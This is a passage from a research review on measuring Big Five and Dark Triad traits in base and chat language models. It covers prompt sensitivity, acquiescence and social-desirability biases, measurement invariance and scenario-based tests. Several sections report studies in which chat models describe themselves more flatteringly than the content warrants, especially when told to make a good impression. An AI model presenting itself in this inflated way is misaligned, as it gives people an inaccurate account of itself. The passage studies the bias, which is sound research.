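The researchers also rewrote the prompt in eight ways for the models with public weights, including as a dialogue between a human and an assistant and as an interview in which the answer followed the label "Me:". The results were very similar to the original ones, so naming a speaker doesn't by itself make base models answer according to content. The researchers found much the same pattern on large surveys of political and social opinions, so it isn't limited to census questions like "What is your sex?",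 which has no obvious answer for an unidentified speaker.

### Wording that affects base and chat models differently

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares base and chat models more directly. The researchers tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at three sizes, all with the same prompt, which asked for a lettered answer and ended with "Answer:". They took questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, changed them in ways known to affect people's answers, and collected 50 valid answers from each model to each version of a question.

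The table shows the average change in percentage points. A positive number means a change in the direction found in human studies, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Change to the question | Base 7B | Base 13B | Base 70B | Chat 7B | Chat 13B | Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options in reverse order | 24.9* | 45.8* | 5.1* | −9.8* | −9.3* | −0.5 |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | −60.4* | −55.1* | −42.2* | −7.1 | −7.3 | 4.0 |
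| Leading wording, such as "Wouldn't you agree...?" | 1.9* | −11.9* | 7.3* | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11.1* |
| Middle option added or removed | 1.1 | −3.5* | 12.2* | 20.1* | 21.3* | 26.5* |

The second row compares how often a model answers "No" when asked whether something is acceptable with how often it answers "Yes" when asked whether to forbid it. People are usually more willing to say they wouldn't allow something than to forbid it, which would give a positive number, but the base models have large negative numbers.

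A preference for the label A could explain this, because "Yes" was option A in both versions. A model that chose A 80% of the time, whatever the question, would choose "No" 20% of the time in the first version and "Yes" 80% of the time in the second. The difference would be −60 points, almost exactly the result for the smallest base model. A preference for the word "Yes" would have the same effect. The base models could therefore produce these results without having any view about forbidding things.

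This change affected the chat models much less, but adding or removing a middle option moved their answers by 20 to 26 points, compared with at most 12 for the base models. The size of an apparent post-training effect on a personality test could therefore depend on whether the scale has a midpoint, even if both models see the same scale.

Chat models also reacted more to misspellings, which barely affect people's answers. Tjuatja and colleagues replaced, swapped or scrambled letters in the questions. In 29 cases, both the base model and its chat version changed their answers significantly. The chat version changed more in 23 of them, and the effect was 81% larger on average. Neither kind of model is therefore more stable in general.

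The results on option order are hard to reconcile with those of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found similar A-bias in base and tuned models. In the table above, the two smaller base models strongly favored options near the top, while their chat versions favored them less than people do or favored options near the bottom. The two studies used different questions and measured order effects differently. Each comparison of base and chat models needs its own check of option order, because the general results don't predict how a particular pair will behave.

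### How far equivalent prompts move Big Five answers

None of these survey experiments uses a personality questionnaire, but Schwager and colleagues tested prompts on one, the BFI, with 13 instruction-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They didn't test any base models, so their results can't show whether post-training makes a model more or less sensitive to prompts.

They started with five personas, each a short description of a different person. They then wrote or collected five versions of each of four other components, which they intended to be equivalent:

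| Component | Examples of the versions |
|---|---|
| Persona wording | The same person described in other words |
| Task instruction | Requests for a rating taken from earlier personality studies |
| Item wording | "Is talkative", "Has a lot to say", "Is often chatting" |
| Option symbols | 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, x1 to x5 |

Combining the versions gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each persona and item. With five personas and 44 items, each model produced 137,500 answer distributions.

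The researchers compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, in scale points, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another puts half on 3 and half on 4, the distance is 0.5. The average distance between two supposedly equivalent prompts ranged from 0.504 for Ministral 3 3B to 1.053 for Qwen3 0.6B. It was about 0.6 for the two 14-billion-parameter models.

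The difference between the average ratings can't be larger than the Wasserstein distance, but it can be much smaller, so these numbers don't mean that the average rating moves by half a point or more. For example, a distribution with all its probability on 3 is a distance of 1 from a distribution split evenly between 2 and 4, but both average 3. Changes on individual items may also cancel when researchers combine the items into a trait score, unless an instruction or symbol pushes all the items in one direction.

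The researchers then estimated how much of the variation each component explained. If R² is the share explained by one component, the artifact share is

sum of R² for the four equivalent components / (that sum + R² for the persona).

If the persona explains 30% of the variation and the four other components together explain 40%, the artifact share is 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%. A share above 50% means that changes that were supposed to be irrelevant explain more of the variation than the change of persona does. The measured share was above 50% for a substantial number of items. Personas had more influence in larger models, but some items remained above 50% even at 14 billion parameters. In most models, the task instruction and the option symbols mattered more than the wording of the item or persona.

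The artifact share depends on how different the five personas are. One is a 28-year-old who enjoys yoga, photography and coding late at night, which gives only weak hints about several Big Five traits. Personas with more extreme traits would have explained more of the variation and so lowered the artifact share. The instructions also weren't perfectly equivalent, since one illustrated the task with a question about liking to spend time with others. The distances between prompts are therefore more useful for other studies than the 50% threshold.

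Low sensitivity to a prompt can also be misleading. The smallest Llama model hardly responded to some prompt components, which Schwager and colleagues interpret as a failure to process them. Base models could likewise ignore an instruction and give the same ratings under every version of it, which a researcher might mistake for a stable personality.

### Item order, negation and the number of items

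*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 open models and found that changing only the order of the questions could also shift personality scores considerably. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, scores had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. Including the earlier conversation sometimes made answers more variable.

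Other studies report much more stable scores, but they repeat the same prompt instead of changing it. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured each system's personality five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. This result doesn't show how much the scores would change under a different but equally reasonable prompt.

*Stable Personas* (2026) followed models through conversations in which they played a person with a trait at low, moderate or high intensity. The average self-report changed by at most 0.20 between the 6th and 18th turns. Observers' ratings of the same high-intensity personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the persona prompt. A stable self-report therefore doesn't guarantee a stable persona, because the behavior that observers see can still weaken.

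Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested 17 models on 693 questions from 39 psychological instruments. They reversed the answer options and negated the statements. A consistent model that agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am not talkative", but most of the models often failed to reverse their answers. A model would fail in this way if it tended to agree with any statement or if it ignored the word "not".

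Chat models can describe themselves more favorably when the prompt contains more questionnaire items. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, varied how many Big Five items a model saw at once. As the number rose, scores moved toward the socially desirable end of each trait, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98.

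The researchers think the shift occurs because a model can infer from several items that it is taking a personality test. Randomizing the order of the items or paraphrasing them did not remove the shift. Reverse-keying all the items reduced it but did not eliminate it, so a habit of agreeing can't fully explain it.

Differences in the number of items per prompt could easily produce a false post-training effect. Suppose a researcher gives a base model one item per prompt, because it tends to lose track of a long form, and gives the chat model the whole questionnaire. If the chat model's scores are more desirable, the number of items could explain the difference. The error would be hard to notice because studies that compare base and chat models directly also find more desirable scores in chat models. Salecha and colleagues tested chat models, so it isn't clear whether a base model would react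 to a long questionnaire in the same way. If it didn't, the apparent effect of post-training would depend on the length of the prompt even when both models got the same one.

### Whether rigid scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring rules that treat differently worded versions of the same answer as different answers. They gave seven chat models questions from six tests of knowledge and reasoning, using 12 prompt templates. They scored the replies with the usual automatic methods, and also by giving another language model the correct answer and having it judge whether each reply matched.

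On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 prompts when scored by the usual method, which compares the log-probabilities of the options. The standard deviation was 0.28, and it fell to 0.005 when a judge model scored the answers instead. The ranking of the four open models also varied much less with the prompt, as the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judge model gave nearly the same results, and human annotators largely agreed with the first judge.

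This is a serious objection to the work of Schwager and colleagues, who also read the models' answers from token probabilities. But the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models put less than 2.2% of their probability outside the permitted options and still had average distances of about 0.6, so their sensitivity didn't come from a failure to produce valid symbols. This doesn't show that the models' written replies would vary as much as the probabilities, however, and the researchers don't resolve that question.

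The objection also has less force for personality items than for science questions. A judge can ignore the difference between "B" and "the second option", but 3 and 4 are different ratings, and there is no correct rating to compare them with. A model that has learned the answer to a science question will probably give it under any clear prompt, whereas its rating of "worries a lot" may be close to a tie between two options. In Hua and colleagues' own human check, all 12 prompts led to the same judgment of right or wrong on 86% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. This suggests that answers depend more on the prompt when the model is less confident in them.

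Rigid scoring also can't explain the effect of the chat template on disclaimers, because Maczan had a judge read full replies. It can't explain the contradictions that Röttger and colleagues found either, because those were between a model's longer written answers under different prompts. Better scoring should remove some of the variation that researchers attribute to prompts, but it won't remove real differences between answers, such as when a chat model says it has no feelings under one prompt and describes its feelings under another.

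## Statistical models that separate traits from response habits

Researchers can find out how much of a score comes from the test format by changing the prompt or by looking for contradictions within a single set of answers. If a model rates both "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet" at 4, it has agreed with two opposite descriptions. Researchers can use such contradictions to estimate how strongly the model leans toward one end of the scale, and then separate that habit from the trait.

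### Splitting a rating into trait and bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each rating as a sum. If respondent i has trait level θᵢ and response bias bᵢ, the rating of item j on a five-point scale is

xᵢⱼ = 3 + kⱼ(θᵢ − 3) + bᵢ + noise,

where 3 is the midpoint and kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait moves the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction. A positive bias is a lean toward agreement, and a negative bias is a lean toward disagreement.

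Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Let R_f and R_r be a respondent's mean ratings of forward and reverse items, before any reverse scoring. Then

R_f = θ + b

R_r = 6 − θ + b.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2θ − 6, and adding them gives 2b + 6. Therefore

trait = 3 + (R_f − R_r) / 2

bias = (R_f + R_r) / 2 − 3.

Here is an invented example for agreeableness:

| | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
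|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of forward items | 3.8 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Mean rating of reverse items | 3.6 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Trait | 3.1 | 4.0 | +0.9 |
| Bias | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

The base model tends to agree with statements even when they contradict each other. Post-training weakens this tendency, which lowers scores on forward items and offsets most of the rise in agreeableness. A questionnaire with only forward items would therefore show a rise of 0.2 points, while one with equal numbers of forward and reversed items would show a rise of 0.9.

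Most questionnaires fall between these two cases. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the usual score after reverse scoring is

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias.

On the BFI, p is 2/10 for openness and 4/9 for agreeableness, so 60% of the bias stays in the openness score and 11% in the agreeableness score. If the changes in the table happened on both traits, the BFI agreeableness score would rise by 0.82 points and the openness score by 0.48.

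Bias can also create an effect. If post-training only made a model more inclined to agree, its BFI scores would rise most on openness, the trait with the largest coefficient in *The Personality Illusion*. But they would also rise slightly on neuroticism, which that study found to be lower in chat models. More agreement could therefore explain part of the openness result but not the whole pattern. Averaging forward and reverse items separately would show how large that part is, and requires no new data.

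The two formulas can mislead when applied to base models. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over the five options gets a trait level of 3 and a bias of zero, the same scores as an unbiased respondent who really is average. Sharpening can also show up as a change in the trait, because it can move expected scores on forward and reverse items in opposite directions.

Another weakness is the assumption that bias affects both kinds of item equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, which describes a short Big Five questionnaire for people, calls this improbable, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation. Language models have trouble with negation too, so Meyer and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the negated reverse items and got nearly the same results.

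### Trait and bias in 56 chat models

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 chat models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They gave the models each item in a fresh context at temperature zero. For each trait, they calculated the correlation between R_f and R_r across respondents.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on forward items will have low averages on reverse items, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. With σ_θ² for the variance of the trait and σ_b² for the variance of the bias, and with little noise left in the averages, the correlation is

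ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²).

Rearranging this gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2.

| Trait | Correlation in chat models | Correlation in people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% in chat models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% in people. Across all five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people. Five models gave the same answer to every item. Without them, the correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74.

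Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, bigger models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between size and absolute bias was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it wasn't statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models had an average absolute bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models, over all the questionnaires and tasks that allowed the calculation. But the researchers limited the open models' output to the permitted answers, while they extracted the proprietary models' answers by text matching, which could explain some of the gap.

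The study included no base models, so its figure of 81% to 90% bias describes differences among chat models, not the effect of post-training. If post-training raised agreeableness by the same amount in all 56 chat models, the increase would add nothing to the variance between them. The estimated trait levels do cluster near the midpoint of 3, which makes a large common shift less likely if base models also start near 3, but researchers would need the base models' answers to check.

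Researchers also cannot assume that post-training makes models more likely to agree with any statement. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, and they doubt that training models to please users explains this. On yes-or-no questions, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a lean toward "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no". Researchers therefore have to estimate each base and chat model's bias separately.

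### Whether the bias ignores content

The word "bias" implies that a model leans the same way whatever an item is about, but the formula can't be used to test this. Suppose a chat model gives a 1 to both "worries a lot" and "is relaxed, handles stress well", because it treats both as claims about feelings it doesn't have. Its estimated trait level is 3 and its bias is −2. Yet the model has responded to the items' content, and it might readily agree with statements about its behavior.

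There is some evidence that models differ in this way. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and summarized each questionnaire with one score per model. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores. To find out what it represented, they had people rate 289 of the items on six properties. Models at one end agreed more with items about inner life, and those at the other end agreed more with socially desirable items.

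The six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the dimension, so this interpretation is partial. The researchers suspect that post-training is the source, since developers may train models to be agreeable but not to present themselves as human. But they tested no base models, and models from the same company sometimes had very different scores. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all.

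If post-training teaches models to deny having feelings, Meyer and colleagues' formulas would count some of that denial as a change in bias. But denial can't explain all of their findings, because they found similar problems in tasks such as choosing between lotteries, where a model doesn't have to say anything about itself.

A more detailed model can separate a general lean from reactions to particular items. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten chat models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant or how concrete each word is. They divided each rating as follows:

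rating = overall mean + effect of the word + effect of the model + effect of this model on this word + noise.

The third term is response bias, and the fourth is a model's individual reaction to a word. The fourth term accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for the gender that models associate with a word. These reactions weren't random, because a model's deviations on one property were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other properties than from other models' deviations.

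The trait-and-bias model treats such reactions as noise, so chat models may still have stable differences apart from bias even when the bias share is large. The same approach could show whether post-training changes a model's ratings in general or only on certain items, but it requires every model to rate every item. Refusals would leave gaps on the items where a chat model may differ most from its base model.

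### High reliability without a trait

A tendency to answer toward one end of the response scale can make a questionnaire look reliable. If the questionnaire has only forward items, models that tend to agree will rate them all high, and models that tend to disagree will rate them all low. The items then correlate, and Cronbach's alpha is high even if the models don't differ in the trait.

Meyer and colleagues tested this with 29 scales and tasks that measure personality or risk-taking. In chat models, the larger a scale's share of reverse-keyed items, the less its items correlated with each other (r = −0.95). This relation was much weaker in people (r = −0.41). On scales with few or no reverse items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 in models, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the correlations were about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 for one task.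 Alpha can be negative because a tendency to agree raises scores on forward items and, after reverse scoring, lowers scores on reverse items.

The researchers repeated this analysis under ten conditions, varying whether the model saw earlier items, whether they took the answer from generated text or token probabilities, and whether they reversed the answer options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, so giving base and chat models the same scoring rule won't remove the problem. Reversing the options on only half of the items might help, but the researchers haven't tested that.

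High reliability is more informative on the IPIP-NEO, which Serapio-García and colleagues used, because its scales are nearly balanced, so a habit of agreeing would lower alpha. Other response habits could still have made their validity results look better. Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) warn in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* that, in people, shared habits can inflate the correlation between two questionnaires that both use Likert items, as the IPIP-NEO and the BFI do.

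### Measurement invariance

A researcher who subtracts a base model's score from a chat model's assumes that the items relate to the trait in the same way in both. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance, and they test it before comparing groups of people, such as speakers of two languages. The usual test assumes that

item rating = intercept + loading × trait + noise.

The loading describes how strongly the rating depends on the trait. As *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains, the intercept is the expected rating from someone with an average level of the trait. Researchers test three increasingly strict levels, which *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out for a large European survey:

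| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Not yet any scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

An apparent post-training effect is a difference in average scores, so checking it requires the strictest of the three tests. For ratings on an ordered scale, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends an equivalent test of thresholds, the trait levels at which a respondent moves from one option to the next.

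Equal reliability doesn't establish invariance. Suppose post-training lowers a model's rating of every statement about having feelings by 0.8 points and changes nothing else. On a neuroticism scale made up of forward-keyed items about feelings, every rating falls by 0.8, and so does the scale score. Alpha stays the same because subtracting a constant doesn't change any variance or correlation. A researcher who checked only alpha would report a less neurotic model, although only the item intercepts had changed.

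Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether invariance holds between people and three chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2. They first gave the models a 50-item IPIP questionnaire that about a million people had taken online. Their measure of agreement bias is the average forward rating minus the average reverse-scored rating of the reverse items:

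R_f − (6 − R_r) = R_f + R_r − 6.

This value is twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' formula. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for each of the other two models, which correspond to biases of 0.3 and 0.75 on the scale used above. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but not statistically significant.

The researchers then gave each model 100 short personas and had it answer the BFI-2, an updated version of the BFI, as each persona. People's answers sort the items into five groups that match the Big Five, but none of the models' answers did. This agrees with the merged traits that Zierahn and colleagues later found in a much larger sample.

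The table shows results with a fresh context for each item. CFI measures how well the answers match the expected structure, which here divides each trait into three narrower parts. The maximum CFI is 1, and Sühr and colleagues treat 0.95 or more as acceptable.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.90 |

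GPT-4's scores are more reliable than people's as measured by alpha, but the factor structure needed to justify interpreting them fits poorly. Adding a factor for general agreement brought the human data close to an acceptable fit, but the calculation did not converge for the language models.

These models are old, and the method may have made the fit worse, because the two GPT models could write only one token and the researchers counted any non-answer as a 3. But a more recent paper, *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), also found poor fit when comparing real survey answers with answers simulated by language models. Even the configural level had an unacceptable fit, and the stricter levels fit worse.

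None of these tests compares base models with chat models, and it isn't obvious which kind is better suited to human questionnaires. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models match human behavior better than the chat models made from them, and that the gap is wider in newer models. That would suggest the questionnaires suit base models better, but Serapio-García and colleagues found that scores were more reliable and valid after instruction tuning. So there is little reason to assume that the items work equally well in both.

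A formal test is difficult because it needs many respondents in each group, and a single base model and chat model provide only one each. Giving each model many personas would add respondents, but a base model may ignore the personas. Researchers can still check whether the scores on all of a scale's items change by a similar amount. If neuroticism scores fall on items that mention feelings but not on items about how someone acts under pressure, the intercepts of the items about feelings have probably changed.

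### Why balanced keys leave desirability in the score

Balanced keys remove a lean toward agreement because agreement raises the ratings of both kinds of item. A preference for making a good impression works differently. It raises "is considerate and kind to almost everyone" and lowers "is sometimes rude to others", which is also what greater agreeableness does. If d is the size of this shift, then

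R_f = θ + b + d

R_r = 6 − θ + b − d.

The formulas from earlier in the section now give a trait estimate of θ + d and a bias estimate of b, so all of d is counted as part of the trait. In the invented example, the chat model's score of 4.0 could mean that its agreeableness is 4.0. It could also mean that its agreeableness is still 3.1, as in the base model, and that choosing the better-looking answer adds the other 0.9. More items of the same kind won't help to tell these explanations apart. On neuroticism, where a low score looks better, the same habit lowers the trait estimate.

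Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis counts desirability as trait variance, so the 81% to 90% they report doesn't include it. Desirability could still explain the shift seen in direct comparisons of base and chat models.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measure desirability separately by changing the instruction. They gave nine chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered the same 60 statements twice per persona, once with an instruction to be as honest as possible and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. The effect size for each trait is

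average change in score across personas / standard deviation of those changes,

with the sign reversed for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a more favorable score. With Likert items, all 45 combinations of model and trait had a positive and statistically significant effect. The researchers describe the effects as similar in size to those in people who are told to fake a good result.

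This is convincing evidence that chat models can give more flattering answers on a Likert questionnaire when told to, but it doesn't show how much they already do so without being told. A chat model that gives the most flattering answers under both instructions would have an effect size near zero.

The measure could also mislead in a comparison with base models, which the study didn't test. A base model might ignore the instruction to make a good impression. Even if it followed the instruction, the effect size would depend on how consistent the change was, as well as how large. A change of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an effect size of 3, while a change of 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 0.6 gives an effect size of 1. The more consistent model would seem to exaggerate more, even though its scores moved half as far.

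### Matched forced choices

To reduce the effect of desirability, Okada and colleagues replaced ratings with comparisons. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each statement's desirability from 1 to 9. As a check, the same two models rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. The researchers then made 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with each pair matched to within 0.18 points of desirability. For example, they paired "Am the life of the party" (6.47) with "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45). The respondent says on a seven-point scale which statement describes it better.

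Suppose a statement's appeal to a model is t + c × s, where t is how well it fits the trait profile, s is its desirability and c is how much the model cares about making a good impression. The model's preference for the right-hand statement then depends on

(t_right − t_left) + c × (s_right − s_left).

When the two statements are equally desirable, the second part is zero, whatever the value of c. With these pairs, only 4 of the 45 effects were still significant. Scores from the pairs matched the personas' intended profiles somewhat less well than the Likert scores did, though most correlations were at least 0.50. The Likert version had an advantage because it collected 60 ratings, while the paired version collected only 30 comparisons.

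However, matching has a serious drawback for comparing base and chat models. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the favorable end of their traits or both describe the unfavorable end. If post-training made a model more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open and less neurotic, all by the same amount, two favorable statements would both describe the model better. If their loadings were equal, the model's preference between them would stay the same, so the questionnaire would show no change.

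Direct comparisons of base and chat models have found a shift close to this pattern. If the shift disappeared with matched pairs, a researcher couldn't conclude that it had come only from a tendency to choose answers that make a good impression. Matched pairs are more useful for measuring relative changes, such as whether post-training raises agreeableness more than openness.

Less closely matched pairs would bring the original problem back. Bäckström and Björklund (2023), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, simulated both formats and found that forced choices recover the same trait information as Likert items, including the desirability, when there are many items and the choices mix positively and negatively keyed statements. Okada and colleagues' questionnaire has 12 pairs with opposite keys, but each includes a neuroticism statement. Since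 low neuroticism is favorable, no pair sets a favorable description against an unfavorable one.

Bäckström and Björklund suggest rewording the items so that neither agreeing nor disagreeing looks better. A Likert scale made of such items could in principle detect a general shift in all five traits without rewarding flattering answers. Researchers would still have to check that the new wording is neutral for both models, because an item that is neutral when a base model answers as an ordinary person might still have an obviously preferable answer for an AI assistant.

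## Tests that use scenarios and free text instead of self-ratings

Some researchers study the advice a model gives or the replies it writes instead of its self-ratings. They do this in three main ways, each of which could be used on a base model and its chat model. Suppose the trait is agreeableness and the question is "My colleague missed a deadline and wants my help. What should I do?"

| Method | What both models get | What the researcher compares |
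|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice scenario | The question and four options, two of them kind | How often each model picks a kind option |
| Fixed replies | The question alone | The probability each model gives to kind and unkind replies that already exist |
| Free text | The question alone | How kind a classifier or judge model finds each model's own reply |

None of these asks a model whether it has feelings, which should reduce refusals. But each has confounds of its own.

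### How TRAIT turns questionnaire items into scenarios

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a multiple-choice test called TRAIT. They started with 71 questionnaire items, 44 from the BFI and 27 from the Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database, and GPT-4 picked the five most relevant. GPT-4 then wrote a question from a user for each situation, 8,000 in total. Each question has four options, two typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low on it. In a sample of 200 items, two psychology professionals could tell the high options from the low ones 97.5% of the time.

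To score a model, the researchers show it each question with the four options in two different orders and read the probabilities of the letters A to D. The options that indicate a high level of the trait are A and C in the first order and B and D in the second. The researchers average each option's two probabilities, which cancels most of any bias toward a particular letter, and take the option with the highest average as the model's answer. The trait score is the percentage of questions with a high-trait answer, so random answers would score about 50.

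The researchers compared TRAIT with older questionnaires on eight tuned models. When the models could write freely, they refused 53.9% of BFI items but only 3.1% of TRAIT's Big Five questions. With multiple-choice answers, the rates were 30.8% and 0.0%. Swapping the positions of the high and low options changed 33.5% of answers on TRAIT, while reversing the scale changed 62.0% on the BFI. The TRAIT figure is still high, since random choices between high and low would change half the time. Rewording the questions affected TRAIT at least as much as the BFI, changing 24.5% and 22.9% of answers respectively.

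None of the eight was a base model, so the refusal rates show only that TRAIT removes a problem with chat models.

### What TRAIT shows about post-training

Lee and colleagues report that tuned models are more agreeable and conscientious than pretrained ones, and less open, less extraverted and lower in Dark Triad traits. Average agreeableness was 78.3 for tuned models and 66.7 for pretrained models. But the tuned group includes GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude, whose base models are not in the pretrained group, so the two groups differ in model family as well as stage of training.

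Their detailed results allow a closer comparison. The table shows four base models and their chat versions, averaged over three prompt templates.

| Pair | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.2 → 60.4 | 55.1 → 47.2 | 53.2 → 76.2 | 33.9 → 38.9 | 48.1 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.9 → 57.7 | 48.4 → 34.6 | 71.5 → 76.6 | 21.7 → 35.8 | 16.9 → 10.6 |
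| Gemma 2B | 66.5 → 70.4 | 55.0 → 42.1 | 58.5 → 70.5 | 29.2 → 32.3 | 46.4 → 29.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 56.7 → 62.1 | 56.1 → 44.5 | 55.7 → 66.7 | 40.2 → 33.2 | 60.1 → 39.2 |

Agreeableness rises in every pair, while extraversion and psychopathy fall. Openness falls in only two of the four pairs, and neuroticism rises in three.

Some of these changes may be false shifts caused by a base model answering almost at random. The OLMo 7B base model scores between about 40 and 60 on all eight traits. A chat model with better reading comprehension will probably score lower on psychopathy, because the low options are usually the sensible ones. OLMo 7B's fall in psychopathy from 60.1 to 39.2 therefore doesn't show that the base model had a psychopathic character that post-training removed.

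The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Here is the apparent effect on psychopathy for each template:

| Pair | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −33.4 | −18.4 | −28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | +2.3 | −9.0 | −12.3 |
| Gemma 2B | −25.2 | −2.2 | −22.4 |
| OLMo 7B | −44.7 | −32.1 | +13.9 |

A researcher who used only the third template would conclude that post-training made OLMo more psychopathic.

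Lee and colleagues also compared the effects of two stages of post-training on Llama 2 7B. Supervised fine-tuning raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered psychopathy by 49.8, and preference optimization then changed no trait by more than 2.7 points. These figures match the scores from the first template. Fine-tuning also had the larger effect with the third template, but the difference was smaller. It lowered psychopathy by 24.0 points, and preference optimization lowered it by another 5.5.

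TRAIT's extraversion score may also partly reflect how well a model gives advice. In one of its examples, a user who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Recommending solo walks counts as introverted, but it also seems to be what the user wants. Post-training could therefore lower a model's extraversion score by making it better at giving advice. Answers also depend heavily on the situation. When the models answered five scenarios based on the same extraversion description, their answers split three to two in 53.1% of cases, compared with 62.5% expected from coin flips.

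### Telling a base model that it is an AI

When a base model continues the text of a TRAIT question, it is unclear who is giving the advice. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Alignment Pretraining* by telling the model that it is an AI system and that a human is asking the question. The prompt ends with "Choice: (", which makes any continuation other than a letter unlikely. They took the most probable letter as the answer and repeated the questions with six versions of the prompt, although the captions to their results mention eight.

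Researchers trained their own models of 6.9 billion parameters to find out whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later behavior. The last part of pretraining included about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with the format. This practice makes the base models' scores easier to interpret, but base models without it may do worse on the same test.

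The base models differed little on the Big Five. The model that had seen almost no text about AI stayed closest to chance, which the researchers say is probably because it had learned little about how an AI system would behave. It also scored higher on the Dark Triad than the model trained on unfiltered text. Most models score well below 50 on these traits, so a model that answers near chance looks more narcissistic or manipulative, as happened with OLMo.

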